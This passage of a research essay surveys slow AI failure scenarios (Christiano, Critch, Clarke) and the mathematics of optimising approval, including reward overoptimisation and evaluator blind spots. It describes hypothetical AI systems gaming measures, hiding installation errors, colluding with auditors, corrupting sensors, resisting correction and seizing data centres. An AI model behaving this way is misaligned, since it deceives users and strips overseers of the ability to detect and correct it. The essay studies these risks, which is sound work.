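Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who also commented on *What failure looks like*, somewhat expected people to solve even Part I by default. Part I seemed to him to depend on human reasoning staying as it is while AI improves, when people could use AI to reason better. Ngo similarly pointed out that search engines have given people far better access to information, even though companies optimise them for simple metrics.

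Christiano agreed that people could benefit enormously, but he worried that their share of influence over the future can shrink even as their understanding grows, because the automated systems around them are improving too. Developers also have to train the tools meant to help people reason. If they reward a tool when its users feel better informed, they are again training it to reduce the feeling of uncertainty. Shah's suggestion works best where users can check the help they get, as with a proof or a forecast whose outcome will soon be known.

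Shulman argued that a slow failure could not last. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse problems such as the manipulation caused by maximising clicks on Facebook. If they had lost that power, they would go on to lose nearly all control. He could imagine one stable mixture, in which AI systems took over the United States and China, for example, while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control.

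The commenter SoerenMind tended to agree that the world ends up at one extreme or the other, but doubted that the first step was so easy. Fairly well-aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. People could safely use the systems' solutions if they could check them, but then supervising AI would have been relatively easy all along.

Shulman's argument is strongest for manipulation that people have already noticed. Facebook's users and critics knew enough about its effects to complain, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 after users complained. In Part I people have trouble noticing the problem, so the AI would have to find it and convince them it was real. They would have to judge whether to believe this AI or all the others telling them things were fine.

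### What Christiano conceded

Shulman also complained that the post made the ending sound too gentle, since by then AI systems would control all the military force that mattered. Christiano accepted that he had been unclear about this, but he still did not think robot armies were a short-term concern in Part I. He thought developers could probably stop their systems from killing people by rewarding actions they expected to lead to acceptable-looking videos, and that the videos would still look acceptable after society had gone off course.

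Shulman responded by quoting the unaligned benchmark, in which a machine with this kind of reward tampers with the camera. Christiano replied that the benchmark described a problem for researchers to solve and was not his forecast. He expected this kind of failure to come late, because most ways of corrupting a sensor involve earlier steps that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise.

Christiano's median forecast was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, his median forecast was that they would still solve enough of it to prevent the most overt failures for a long time, at least if time is measured by how much happens. Part I therefore describes a world where people nearly solve intent alignment, which is why so little in it looks like an attack.

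Christiano also conceded that Part I was misleading about time. He expected AI to speed up economic and technological change so much that the whole period might seem brief to an onlooker, with a takeover perhaps about a year after things go wrong. He had focused on this period because it was people's last chance to prevent the outcome.

This concession weakens the comparison with human institutions. The false waiting lists at Phoenix took three years to become a scandal, and the fake accounts at Wells Fargo took eleven. If Part I lasts a year or two, inspectors and journalists working at that speed would be too late.

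### What would make it permanent

People might still notice the problem and switch the systems off. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, described five reasons why they might not.

The first three mainly cause delay. A company or government that gives up a useful but badly aimed system falls behind rivals that keep theirs, so each waits for the others. People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions; Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. People also honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, because one side can point to good statistics while the other has only a vague sense that life could be better.

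Dependence on AI makes the situation harder to reverse. If AI systems do most of the work of doctors and lawyers, societies will probably close most of their medical and law schools, and after a generation few people could do that work themselves. Clarke compares this to learning that electricity would make the distant future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and perhaps for flaws in the research, but they probably wouldn't give up electricity.

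The last reason is that the systems themselves resist correction, sometimes through persuasion. Clarke imagines an automated police service that has to minimise complaints by the end of each day. It might offer better protection to people who don't file complaints, but it wouldn't run a long campaign to convince the public that complaining is pointless, because that wouldn't work by the end of the day. A more general system could go further by dividing the reformers' attention between issues or cutting funds for research into better goals.

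Clarke's closest historical comparison is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes that sold land to the British for guns and tools gained from the trade, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the sales made room for more settlers, and once the British were established they broke agreements about land use, confiscated more land and fought wars against Māori. Each sale could make sense for the tribe that made it, but through the combined sales Māori lost much of their control over the country. The analogy is limited because the settlers wanted the land for themselves, and Part I's account doesn't depend on a goal of that kind.

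Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, thought dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect permanence. He was less worried that AI would be impossible to inspect. He argued that researchers can examine the inside of an AI system far more easily than a human brain, so replacing people with AI one at a time would not necessarily make an institution harder to understand. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that it is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because people can ask the editor.

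Christiano's view of what makes the problem permanent brings the two parts of his story closer together. In a later remark, which a commenter quoted under *What failure looks like*, he said he counted catastrophic versions of Part I as a kind of "misaligned power-seeking", which he thought was the main way the problem becomes permanent. So people can be misled and lose influence without any system seeking power, but on his account they could probably recover unless some systems did.

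It is unclear how bad the permanent state would be. Clarke lists possibilities ranging from gradual extinction to a world that is better than today's but in which people control only a small part of what they might have had. Clarke thinks Christiano had in mind an outcome near the better end, with human values as one force among many, but sees no clear reason why that outcome should be the most likely.

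Christiano still held much the same picture in an interview with Filan (2021). He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing happens, and can't find out who is responsible. He expected this gradual drift because he didn't expect people to push back very hard. If they did, he thought the result could be violent conflict. He guessed that alignment failures make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, an average that includes cases where alignment succeeds.

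## 2021: Christiano's second account, in which the warning systems report no trouble

In Christiano's 2019 account, people repair their proxies until the repairs become too complicated for them. In April 2021 he published a second story that describes those repairs in detail. Its society punishes fraud, audits its auditors and installs sensors almost everywhere, but it still loses control.

His story, which he didn't offer as a forecast, describes a world where alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently than he expected, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these, meaning he thought 80% to 90% of the possibilities were less extreme.

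### From judging plans to judging results

The story begins with an economic boom. AI systems run factories and construction sites, invest money based on audits by other AI systems, and design new AI systems. At first people understand most of this. Developers can train a system to design factories by rewarding designs that look good to people, because people can still see why one design is better than another.

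Then the designs become too complicated for people to tell what the robots in a factory are doing or why, and the case for an investment depends on predictions about the economy that people can't assess. So they start to reward results. An investment system earns reward when the client's balance rises, a factory when auditors value its output highly, and a defence system when the city stays safe in a war game.

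The systems soon find ways to produce these results without the outcomes they are supposed to indicate. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out when he tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it has no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt its outgoing communications to make everything look fine.

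People fix all three problems. If they later discover a fraud, they give the system that committed it a large negative reward. If an audit turns out to be wrong, they use the corrected figure and add a penalty. They check on the city by satellite as well as through its own reports. The systems' reward now depends partly on nothing looking suspicious next year, so they learn to treat a good early figure as only a sign of how they will be rewarded.

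### Why better measurement only delays the failure

After these repairs, a system's reward depends on what people will believe once the auditors and investigators have finished. That is much closer to the outcome than a quarterly figure is, but it is still a belief. Suppose an adviser earns 10 points for honest investing and 30 for a fraud that looks more profitable, but loses 100 if anyone later recognises the fraud. If the chance of that is p, then

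average reward for fraud = 30 − 100p

Fraud earns more than honesty whenever p is below 20%. A penalty of 1,000 points lowers the threshold to 2%. More audits also help by raising p for the kinds of fraud auditors know how to find. But a fraud that nobody will ever recognise still earns 30 points, however large the penalty.

Better measurement therefore works for a long time. Each new sensor rules out some ways of faking a result, and honest work is often the easiest way left to earn the reward. In the story, people use AI to predict the readings of huge numbers of sensors so they will notice anything odd. A threat against an auditor shows up on an office camera or in recorded emails, and if someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others can record it.

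The same method deals with crime by drones. Drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to an owner, so governments introduce rules that make attacks traceable. People don't understand how the rules work, but they know that there are more cameras and more complicated bookkeeping, and that their cities are safe again. They judge treaties between countries the same way, by the fact that nobody is dying. One commenter asked how they would know even that, since people already rely on the news to learn what happens elsewhere.

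By this stage AI systems build and maintain the sensors, the communications and the rules. Their reward depends on nobody reporting a problem, so people are checking AI systems with other AI systems that have the same incentive.

For a while people can still shut everything down. But a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can show it good forecasts of what would happen. People are frightened, but they also have beautiful new homes and better health, and nobody can point to any harm.

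### Watchdogs that always find something

Some of the AI systems act as watchdogs. Early on, they explain why a particular development could become dangerous, people understand the explanation, and governments act on it. This works only while people can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

People can reward a watchdog for true warnings only if they can check them. Once they can't, they end up rewarding warnings that sound alarming, and a capable system can always produce one. Asking other AI auditors doesn't help, because some report no problem, while others, which people have trained to be more sceptical, always report one but say they can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. When people take a factory apart, they find huge numbers of robots and components and can't work out what they are for.

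Christiano writes that people become numb to the warnings. This is a reasonable response. Suppose 1% of factories are dangerous, and a watchdog warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. A warning then raises the chance that a factory is dangerous from 1% to about 15%, high enough to be worth investigating. If the watchdog warns about every factory, a warning leaves the chance at 1%, so people learn nothing from it.

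The reports remain good to the end. The systems avoid any plan whose forecast shows a disaster on camera, which leaves plans that take over the cameras. In the final stage, machines insert security flaws into some sensors, destroy others too quickly for anyone to notice, and seize the data centres. They replace the training data with permanent good news and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The systems then have the best possible reports, and people can no longer correct them.

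In a comment, Christiano guessed that people would most likely either die as a side effect of the takeover of the sensors or survive, happy but powerless, on a negligible share of the AI systems' resources. He didn't say which was more likely.

The experts in the story aren't surprised. They could improve the sensors only by thinking of new ways things might go wrong, and they did this far too slowly to keep up with the automated economy.

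### How much depends on the assumptions

Christiano called this an "outer" alignment failure, meaning that the fault lies in what training rewards. The systems learn from their training to make things look good to people who have plenty of sensors and hindsight. They plan their deceptions, but have no further goal in doing so. He considered the lack of a further goal one of the least realistic parts of the story. If the systems had some other goal and behaved well in order to gain power, they wouldn't need to keep up the deception forever. They would only need to stop people from taking back control. He thought the failure would usually come somewhat earlier in that case.

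He also doubted that society would be so competent and united. He thought there was a likely family of stories in which AI systems commit fraud and steal from people much earlier, and the institutions that should correct this break down. People in those stories would at least know that something was wrong.

Christiano guessed that it would take between three and 30 years to get from a slightly strange world to one that AI had completely transformed. The story assumes about three, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought people would make much more progress on alignment if they had more time, and he gave this as the main reason the story ends worse than he expected.

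One commenter thought people would continue to understand enough. The commenter argued that modern technology is already very complex, but someone understands each layer of it, and reports still show how well a design performs for its cost. Christiano replied that knowing a system through reports of its results was the kind of understanding that scared him. He warned that efforts to reduce near misses might turn them into full-blown catastrophes.

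Another commenter pointed out that an AI would have trouble hiding a machine gun in a steering wheel, especially if it bought parts from independent suppliers. The commenter who had raised the first objection replied that an AI would be more likely to leave out a piece of the car's structure that no crash test required. The car would pass every test, but people would die in accidents they would have survived in a more conservatively designed car. This is more plausible than the machine gun, but accident records would reveal it, so it resembles the early frauds in the story more than the story's ending.

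### Why no inspector exposes the others

Christiano said the systems in the story compete all the time, for example as marketing systems for rival burger chains. A commenter therefore asked why an inspector system wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the preparations for taking over the cameras.

Christiano agreed that it would if people could understand the evidence. They would then train systems to explain such risks, and wouldn't need much conflict between AI systems. His story requires a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. The plan might depend on tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or on new AI systems that people know only through other systems' predictions. An experiment to settle the question might be too expensive.

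An inspector doesn't have to explain the whole plan if it can show people one thing they can check, such as a camera that keeps sending pictures of an empty road while a truck is parked in front of it. The story needs every step to be free of such evidence until it is too late, which is a demanding requirement. Christiano accepted that this was one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual view. He expected events to become incomprehensible eventually, but thought AI systems would more likely have time to help solve alignment first.

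Christiano had no strong view on whether the systems would coordinate explicitly. He thought that if many of them did better when people were deluded, they would tend to make that happen.

### Wei Dai and slow persuasion

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, thought the first problem would instead be countries, political factions and individuals using AI to aim propaganda at one another. He asked what would stop people from going collectively insane.

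Christiano answered that the AI in his story is still aligned enough to protect people, and that most people would never see hostile messages. He imagined ignoring strangers and having automated systems read most messages first and tell him what effect the sender intended. Senders would often have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, and would face a penalty if he would conclude on reflection that the message had harmed him. He compared the problem to cybersecurity, and thought civilisation might fail to cope with it even though it was not especially hard in principle.

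Dai then described a slower attack. He might tell his AI to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, perhaps for years, and gradually convert Christiano to some ideology without setting off the filters. Dai asked how a filter would tell this from an ordinary conversation about morality.

Dai suggested that one answer might be for the filter to learn what he would naturally say and flag anything unusual. But people sometimes change their minds in unexpected ways. If Dai did, his own AI might warn him that he was more likely to be blocked if he told Christiano. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted people would think. If the filters were wrong, people might be unable to work together to fix them, because any proposed change could be part of an attack.

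The filter Christiano had in mind would look at a message's effect on the reader instead of judging whether the sender was genuine. Suppose an attacker's AI writes many plausible messages and sends the one most likely to push the reader towards a false conclusion. A filter with equally good AI can make the same prediction. After several such messages, it would detect that the reader's errors kept going in one direction.

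But the filter can check only the message that arrives, not the alternatives the attacker saw. Christiano conceded that the filter might be unable to tell whether a message was selected to persuade or was a good argument. He thought this could happen only where the right answer depends on things that other people know but the reader and his AI don't. Dai worried about philosophical errors that neither the reader nor his AI could recognise.

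Christiano replied that he hoped people would put off their hardest moral questions until the period of rapid change was over, but he worried that they would keep arguing online and tell their AI not to protect them. His filter works best against threats and checkable falsehoods. Training it on users' complaints would fail against slow persuasion in the same way as the other repairs in the story, because someone an attacker has converted won't complain.

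### Critch's account of competing firms

Christiano had written his story some months before a similar post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch reminded him to publish it. Critch's post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, appeared on 31 March 2021. A multipolar scenario has several powerful actors, and in Critch's main example the pressure comes from competition between companies.

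The companies buy software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers discover that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that can operate without anyone outside it. Each company's aim is roughly to maximise production in its industry.

Customers get plenty of cheap goods, which makes the companies hard to challenge in court, because antitrust policy uses a consumer welfare standard. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The companies also stop using banks for their transactions, so regulators have little to audit.

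In Christiano's story, people can no longer tell true warnings from false ones by the time the takeover comes. In Critch's story, people eventually become certain that the companies' objectives threaten their survival, but by then they depend on the companies and can't stop them. The machines don't need farmland, drinking water or oxygen, so these gradually run out.

Critch retold the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to avoid being left behind, and the ending stayed the same. He called this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there even if the leader changes and one person wanders off. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea and commented as tkgilbert, suggested looking at the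 structure of the market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, instead of at particular firms.

In a faster version, automated organisations choose news articles that portray them favourably. They also build free houses, and when house prices fall, they give many homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation.

In a later review included with Critch's post, the reviewer objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can often stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel.

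### Is the fault in each machine or in how they interact?

Critch asked Christiano which machines in his story were misaligned, and Christiano replied that all of them were. Each one looks for, and finds, plans that people will judge to be good in hindsight. He thought people lose out because none of the machines was trying to get them what they wanted, not because of some unexpected effect of the machines' interaction.

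He saw the same fault in the production web. He asked why an automated chief executive that was really trying to help its shareholders wouldn't tell the board what was coming. He also asked why, if it could still get electricity and new factories, it couldn't get food and oxygen for the people it worked for.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. It may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board decides that "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement.

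Christiano thought this system was plainly misaligned, because it kept the board happy from day to day while moving further from what the board wanted. He also doubted that caring about people would cost a company much. He estimated that a company reinvesting 95% of its income, when the average was 99%, would lose about half its share of the economy by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the loss is closer to 30%.

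Shulman added that a few governments could force a slowdown, and that they already regulate companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. He expected these governments to act if their AI advisers were honest about the danger. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance this century that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity died out, compared with at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

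Critch's board story shows convincingly how people might give up oversight step by step without being deceived. His ending is harder to explain without misaligned machines, because the advisers would have to let their owners die without giving them a warning they could act on. Shah thought, and Critch agreed, that each story needed failures of both alignment and coordination, and that a large improvement in either would make it implausible.

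One commenter suggested that the dispute might depend on how hard the board's checks are. If a small team can do them in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and boards could keep it under control by agreeing to always do the checks. If the checks take a large fraction of the effort it took to train the system, such an agreement is unlikely to last.

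## 2018 to 2024: the mathematics of selecting for approval

The slow-failure accounts rest on the assumption that repeatedly keeping whatever people approve of can make the results more persuasive over time, even if nobody wants to persuade anyone. A short calculation shows how this can happen and under which assumptions.

### The best of 100 answers

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and the developer keeps the one people approve of most. Researchers call this best-of-n sampling, and it works as a simple stand-in for training. Suppose also that

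approval = quality + persuasiveness

Quality is how good the answer is, and persuasiveness is anything else about it that raises approval, such as confidence or flattery. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. The standard deviation is 1 for quality and 2 for persuasiveness, so answers vary more in persuasiveness than in quality. The two are independent, so good answers are no more or less persuasive than bad ones.

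Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add, so approval has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer's approval is about 2.51 × 2.24 = 5.61.

On average, this total divides between quality and persuasiveness in proportion to their variances. Quality gets one fifth, or 1.12, and persuasiveness gets four fifths, or 4.49. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the general rule for a score equal to the true value plus independent noise.

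So the winner is better than an average answer by 1.12, though a developer who could select for quality directly would have gained 2.51. But people also overestimate the winner by 4.49. The overestimate is this large because persuasiveness is assumed to vary more than quality, and the calculation uses the square of each spread. If the spreads were equal, half of the gain in approval would come from quality. The calculation does not involve what the model is trying to do.

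Now suppose that better answers tend to be less persuasive, with a correlation of −0.6. This might happen if careful answers contain doubts or bad news. The covariance of quality and persuasiveness is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2. The variance of approval includes this covariance twice, so it is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6. The standard deviation is about 1.61, and the winner's approval is about 4.05.

Each part's fraction of that 4.05 is its variance plus the covariance, divided by 2.6. For persuasiveness this is (4 − 1.2) / 2.6, so persuasiveness rises by about 4.36. For quality it is (1 − 1.2) / 2.6, so quality falls by about 0.31, and the answer people like best is now worse, on average, than one picked at random.

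A negative correlation isn't enough by itself. Quality falls only if

correlation < −(standard deviation of quality / standard deviation of persuasiveness)

which is −0.5 in this example. If persuasiveness varied no more than quality, the correlation would have to be below −1, which is impossible, and selecting for approval could not lower quality.

| Correlation of quality and persuasiveness | Change in quality | Change in persuasiveness |
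|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.90 | +4.74 |
| 0 | +1.12 | +4.49 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +4.35 |
| −0.6 | −0.31 | +4.36 |

The numbers are only illustrative, and the normal distribution is a reassuring assumption because it makes extreme values very rare. Suppose quality and persuasiveness are again independent, but one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 100 points of approval regardless of quality. A batch of 100 answers usually contains no trick, and the expected gain in quality is still about 1.0. A batch of 1,000 contains one on average, and if there is exactly one, the answer containing it is chosen however good or bad it is. Across all batches of 1,000, the expected gain drops to about 0.6, when without the trick it would have risen to about 1.45. Selecting from more answers has made the result worse, even though quality and persuasiveness are still independent.

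In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. They prove that which version applies depends largely on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. Long-tailed errors, where extreme differences are relatively common, make the strong version more likely.

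### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the failures that people attribute to Goodhart's law into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting on the measure partly selects for the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The best-of-100 calculation, in which quality and persuasiveness are independent, is another example.

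In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at extreme values. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model learns to reward length without limit, even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. Long answers may be good because they are informative, and if so, padding an answer raises its score without making it more informative.

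In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure, as the English ambulance trusts did when they altered their recorded response times. Deliberate superpersuasion would be another example. Unplanned manipulation can arise without an adversary, because the other three mechanisms can reward flattery or false reports that a model produces by chance.

*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional type the easiest to beat, since one can correct for it statistically. In the independent example, a developer who knew the two spreads could divide every approval score by five to get estimates of quality that are accurate on average. That would fix the overconfidence but wouldn't change which answer scores highest, because the scores would stay in the same order. The extremal type is harder to anticipate, since the measure can work well until the optimisation becomes strong and then fail with little warning.

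### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before the answers get worse. Asking people at every step would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the smaller ones.

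The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would have written, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks when d reaches α / 2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for batches of up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve that bends more slowly.

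Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from it, so the penalty only had an effect like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings.

Under the rule for independent normal noise, the gold score should never fall, but it did. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the language model moved towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

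These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

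Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as the developer allowed enough optimisation to use them. At that rate, doubling the gain achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. They also found that reward optimisation behaves much like using noisy preferences to pick the best of a series of draws from a normal distribution, which supports using the best-of-100 calculation as a rough model.

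All of this work treats the gold score as correct by definition, so none of it measures how often people are fooled. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the curves show how far the proxy reward is from the human reward, but not whether the human reward matches what we want. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation, and mentioned a robotic hand trained on human feedback that had learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

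### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The raters of the robotic hand could see only part of what it was doing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of situation mathematically. In its model, the AI can see everything relevant, while the evaluator sees only some of it, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems better given that belief. With unlimited data, ordinary RLHF then trains the AI to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator.

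How good something looks can be written as

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

When the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, it has a higher apparent value but a lower true value, so evaluators must overestimate it more than the best behaviour, or underestimate it less. This argument is the core of Lang and colleagues' theorem, which also assumes that what the evaluator sees is determined by what happened.

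"When Your AIs Deceive You" (2024) uses the term "deceptive inflation" for behaviour that makes people overestimate an AI more than other behaviour would, and so looks better to them. In its example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation appears in the log, but if the log is blank, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

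Suppose a failure that the user knows about is worth −5, a concealed failure −8 because it will cause trouble later, and a skipped installation 0. If the user thinks a blank log conceals a failure with probability h, they value the log at −8h and prefer it to an error message whenever h is below 62.5%. Training then rewards concealment unless users are quite suspicious. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for their own version of the example, and in simulations, training switched from concealing errors to reporting them exactly at that threshold.

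The other failure they describe, overjustification, is wasting effort on looking good. A doctoral student who meets their adviser for an hour a week could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest discussing what to do next. If the student spends the whole hour proving how much they did, the adviser is better informed but the hour is less useful. An assistant can do the same by filling its log with detail to reassure a suspicious user. So making evaluators more suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because it can replace concealment with overjustification.

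The theorem shows that at least one of the two failures occurs, but not how large it will be. It also describes the end point of training with unlimited data, which a real system may never reach. Its definition of deception requires only that the behaviour increases overestimation and scores better as a result, not that it is intended, so it is a close formal match for unplanned manipulation.

### Outcomes the target leaves out

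In the best-of-100 calculation, quality fell only because it was negatively correlated with persuasiveness. Limited resources are one reason to expect such a correlation, and they are why the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model dropped discussion to prepare pupils for a test. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a powerful optimiser makes these trade-offs indefinitely.

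Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards its target, revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four values are 5. The total then falls while the target keeps rising. If no value can go below zero, the system stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being at zero, and a total of 14.1.

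Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, everything missing from the target ends at its lowest possible level. If anything were left, the system could take a little of it and use the resources to raise its score. They also give a condition under which the result becomes arbitrarily bad. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and something missing from the target must be able to fall low enough.

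Neth argues that this condition is too weak to show that optimisation will do harm in a particular case, since whatever the target omits may be unable to fall very far. Neth also considers it too strong, because it excludes any situation where things can get only so bad, and optimising a proxy can clearly do harm there too.

He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. The condition holds when something missing from the target is currently above its minimum, and any possible world in which it had fallen to its minimum would be worse than the present one. In that case, optimising the target eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. The recommender meets this condition because a state with no diversity can total at most 17.3, less than the original 18.8.

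Actual Balance seems plausible for much of what people care about and can't easily measure. A country with no privacy or no honest journalism would probably be worse than most countries are now, whatever else improved. But Neth emphasises that the result holds only in the long run and does not establish how long the early improvement lasts. A real system may also lack the control to push everything else to its minimum.

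### Systems that gain by changing their users

So far the judge has stayed the same, but a system that people use every day can also change the judge. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a news recommender whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable, for instance by shifting their interests or driving away those who are hard to predict. The paper defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that a system causes in its own future inputs.

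Such a change can be good. A collision alarm that works well reduces collisions, as intended. The change is a problem when developers want a system to predict people more accurately and it does so by making them more predictable.

An incentive to change users can exist without affecting what a system learns. For example, a recommender rewarded only for the current click gets no reward for making users easier to predict later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they tested whether it stays hidden when developers add another layer of selection.

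In one test, a program had to guess two random numbers that averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one, the other stopped varying on the next turn and became easy to predict. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never exploited this. The researchers then trained groups of programs in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The larger groups often learned to make the bad guess. The replacement step compared programs by their later results, so it favoured those that had made their later guesses easier.

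They also built a simulated news service in which showing people a topic makes them more interested in it, and users become more or less loyal depending on how much they like what they see. Some drift was therefore built in. When the researchers selected among 20 recommenders, accuracy improved faster than under ordinary training, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems could not exploit users' responses to what they were shown.

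The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how easily real people change, but it weakens one reason for optimism about short-term rewards. Clarke's automated police service has to minimise complaints by the end of each day, so it would gain nothing by campaigning against complaining. But suppose a city runs 20 such services and every few months replaces the worst with copies of the best. This process would favour any service whose daily habits happened to discourage people from complaining later.

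Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that no program benefited from the changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

### When training on approval is harmless

Approval is a safe target when people can see everything that matters to them. Lang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that if evaluators see everything that happened, and favour better results with the probabilities RLHF assumes, enough comparisons reveal which behaviour is best. Someone who asks an assistant to shorten their own paragraph is close to this situation, since they know what it was meant to say and can read the result.

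An evaluator who knew exactly how an assistant behaves could rate it correctly without watching it, but nobody knows a new system that well. Developers could instead try to allow for what evaluators can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations by giving the training process a correct description of the evaluator's beliefs. It found the best behaviour in three of them, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. It failed in a version of the software installation example. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to suppress errors, so the evaluator's choices don't show how much they mind the suppression.

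Collecting new ratings during training helps correct a reward model that has misjudged what people like, but it doesn't correct the people's own mistakes. Gao and colleagues calculated that regularly retraining the reward model on fresh labels should delay the fall in the gold score, under some simplifying assumptions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two remedies for targets that leave something out. The first is to prevent the system from affecting anything outside its target, so that every gain in the target is a real gain. The second is for people to keep changing the target so that it always contains what they currently care about most. This works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The second remedy is the mathematical version of the repairs in Christiano's 2019 story, and it fails for the reason he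 gave if the systems become too fast or too complicated for people to keep up.

Neth objects that anyone who can carry out the second remedy must be able to measure everything they care about, and so hardly needs a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of optimising the best available proxy and stopping when things get worse. People then need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, but the effects may be delayed, and other causes may hide them. If the only sign of trouble is a fall in approval, the rule gives no protection against a system that keeps approval high.

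## Unplanned manipulation compared with deliberate persuasion by one agent

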